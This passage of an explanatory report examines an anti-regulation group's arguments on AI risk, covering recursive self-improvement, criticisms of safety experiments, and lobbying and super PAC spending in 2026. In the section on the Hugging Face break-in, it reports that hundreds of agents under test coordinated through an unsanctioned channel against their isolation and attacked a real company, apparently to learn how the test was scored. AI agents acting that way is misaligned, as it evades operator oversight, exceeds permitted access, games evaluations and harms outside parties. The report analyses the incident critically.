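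Nobody is known to have credited AFTF with any of these outcomes, and AFTF says that Americans for Prosperity led the January letter. There is also no known federal lobbying registration for AFTF or record of it meeting officials, although a small group could do everything described here without registering. Replies to an agency's published request for comments do not count as lobbying contacts, and an organisation with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying.

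### Diminishing returns and runaway progress

Chau also tried to show that the fear behind much AI-risk regulation was mistaken. The fear, known as "recursive self-improvement", is that AI could improve AI research, which would produce better AI, and so on until progress ran out of control. From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, which AFTF also lists among its research, puts the chance of this far below 0.01 per cent. Chau argued that discoveries have become harder to find in every field in history. Microscopes improved biology and companies reinvest their profits, but neither biology nor companies grew without limit.

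History cannot support a probability as low as 0.01 per cent. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives a probability of 1 in *n* + 2 after *n* cases without it. To reach 0.01 per cent, Chau would need about ten thousand independent fields of research comparable with AI, and no earlier field produced its own researchers.

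Progress can also accelerate despite diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes 1.7 times as much research as the one before. If the software does the research, and each doubling lets it do twice as much a month, the next doubling takes 1.7 ÷ 2 = 0.85 times as long, so progress speeds up even though discoveries are getting harder. If each doubling took 2.4 times as much research, the next would take 1.2 times as long and progress would slow.

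The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the returns diminish. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that the feedback is probably strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns, though limited computing power for experiments and the time needed to train each new model could prevent this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that in the most extreme case, growth would head towards infinity at a fixed date, but only if the time needed to complete each loop shrank rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without that. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is closer to Chau's view and holds that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden take-off.

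The claim that progress is continuous, meaning that it comes without sudden jumps, is separate from any claim about whether it is speeding up or slowing down. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index, reported in 2026 that the best score on the index had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models that month, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

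The straight line fits continuity fairly well, although the arrival of reasoning models brought a much steeper slope. It does not fit a general slowdown, or a runaway, which would bend the line upwards. It cannot show whether returns to research are diminishing, because the index measures only results, and companies were spending far more to get them. The shape of the line also depends on the scale. Epoch AI's separate test for acceleration uses the logarithm of the length of tasks that models can complete, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

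One of Chau's premises no longer holds. He wrote in 2024 that AI systems struggled with "menial cosmetic software changes" and were nowhere near directing their own research. AI systems now do much of the leading labs' programming and a growing share of their research. Chau himself asked readers to defer to future evidence over his model.

### "Rigged experiments" and the Hugging Face break-in

In its March 2025 comment, AFTF claimed that papers by AI safety researchers "largely consist of rigged experiments" that produce the results their authors want, but it named no paper. Safety researchers do build artificial situations, for example by giving a model a goal and then an obstacle it can remove only by cheating. Such an experiment can show that a model is capable of cheating, but it is little help in estimating how often the model would cheat in ordinary use. To call the experiment rigged,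 AFTF needed evidence that the researchers had concealed or manipulated something, and it did not offer any.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

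AFTF's explanation for alarming findings, that researchers arrange them, does not fit this incident, because OpenAI had nothing to gain from the result and the victim was a real company outside the test. The incident showed that a large group of agents could coordinate against their operator's restrictions and do real damage without any person intending it. It does not show that the papers AFTF had in mind were sound, since that depends on each paper's methods.

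The break-in is much weaker evidence about extreme risks. The test required hacking, and the agents seem to have been looking for information about their scores, which is very different from seeking power over people. METR's findings don't show that the agents could have resisted a determined effort to shut them down or caused mass casualties. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts showed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The break-in supports the groups' request for mandatory independent audits more than it supports their claim about existential risks.

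The case also tests AFTF's principle that the law should punish misuse, because no person ordered the attack. The BALANCE AI Act would make those who benefit from an AI system accountable for its output, which apparently includes OpenAI as the operator. A court could apply that provision after the damage, but the provision would not require anyone to check beforehand that the agents were properly isolated.

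### AFTF beside the larger lobbies

The companies and donors on AFTF's side of the debate had far more money than AFTF did. In 2024, Politico described a loose campaign against strict AI rules, led by IBM and Meta with help from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. It also described how particular lawmakers had changed, including Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had said AI "freaked" him out but now wanted to know exactly what harm a law was supposed to stop. No comparable account exists of AFTF persuading a legislator.

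AFTF's opponents also paid professional lobbyists. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, had spent $2.81 million on lobbying since April 2024, according to Legis1, and hired another lobbying firm in January 2026.

Leading the Future is an even larger operation, a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Its advocacy arm, Build American AI, signed both 2026 coalition letters alongside AFTF.

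The network's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours regulation, together spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, who lost the Democratic primary in June. The spending figures come from an analysis of election filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million left.

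In November, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, including the candidate they backed most heavily in the general election, in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), voters' anger about data centres helped the Democrats, whose new majorities will decide what happens to preemption.
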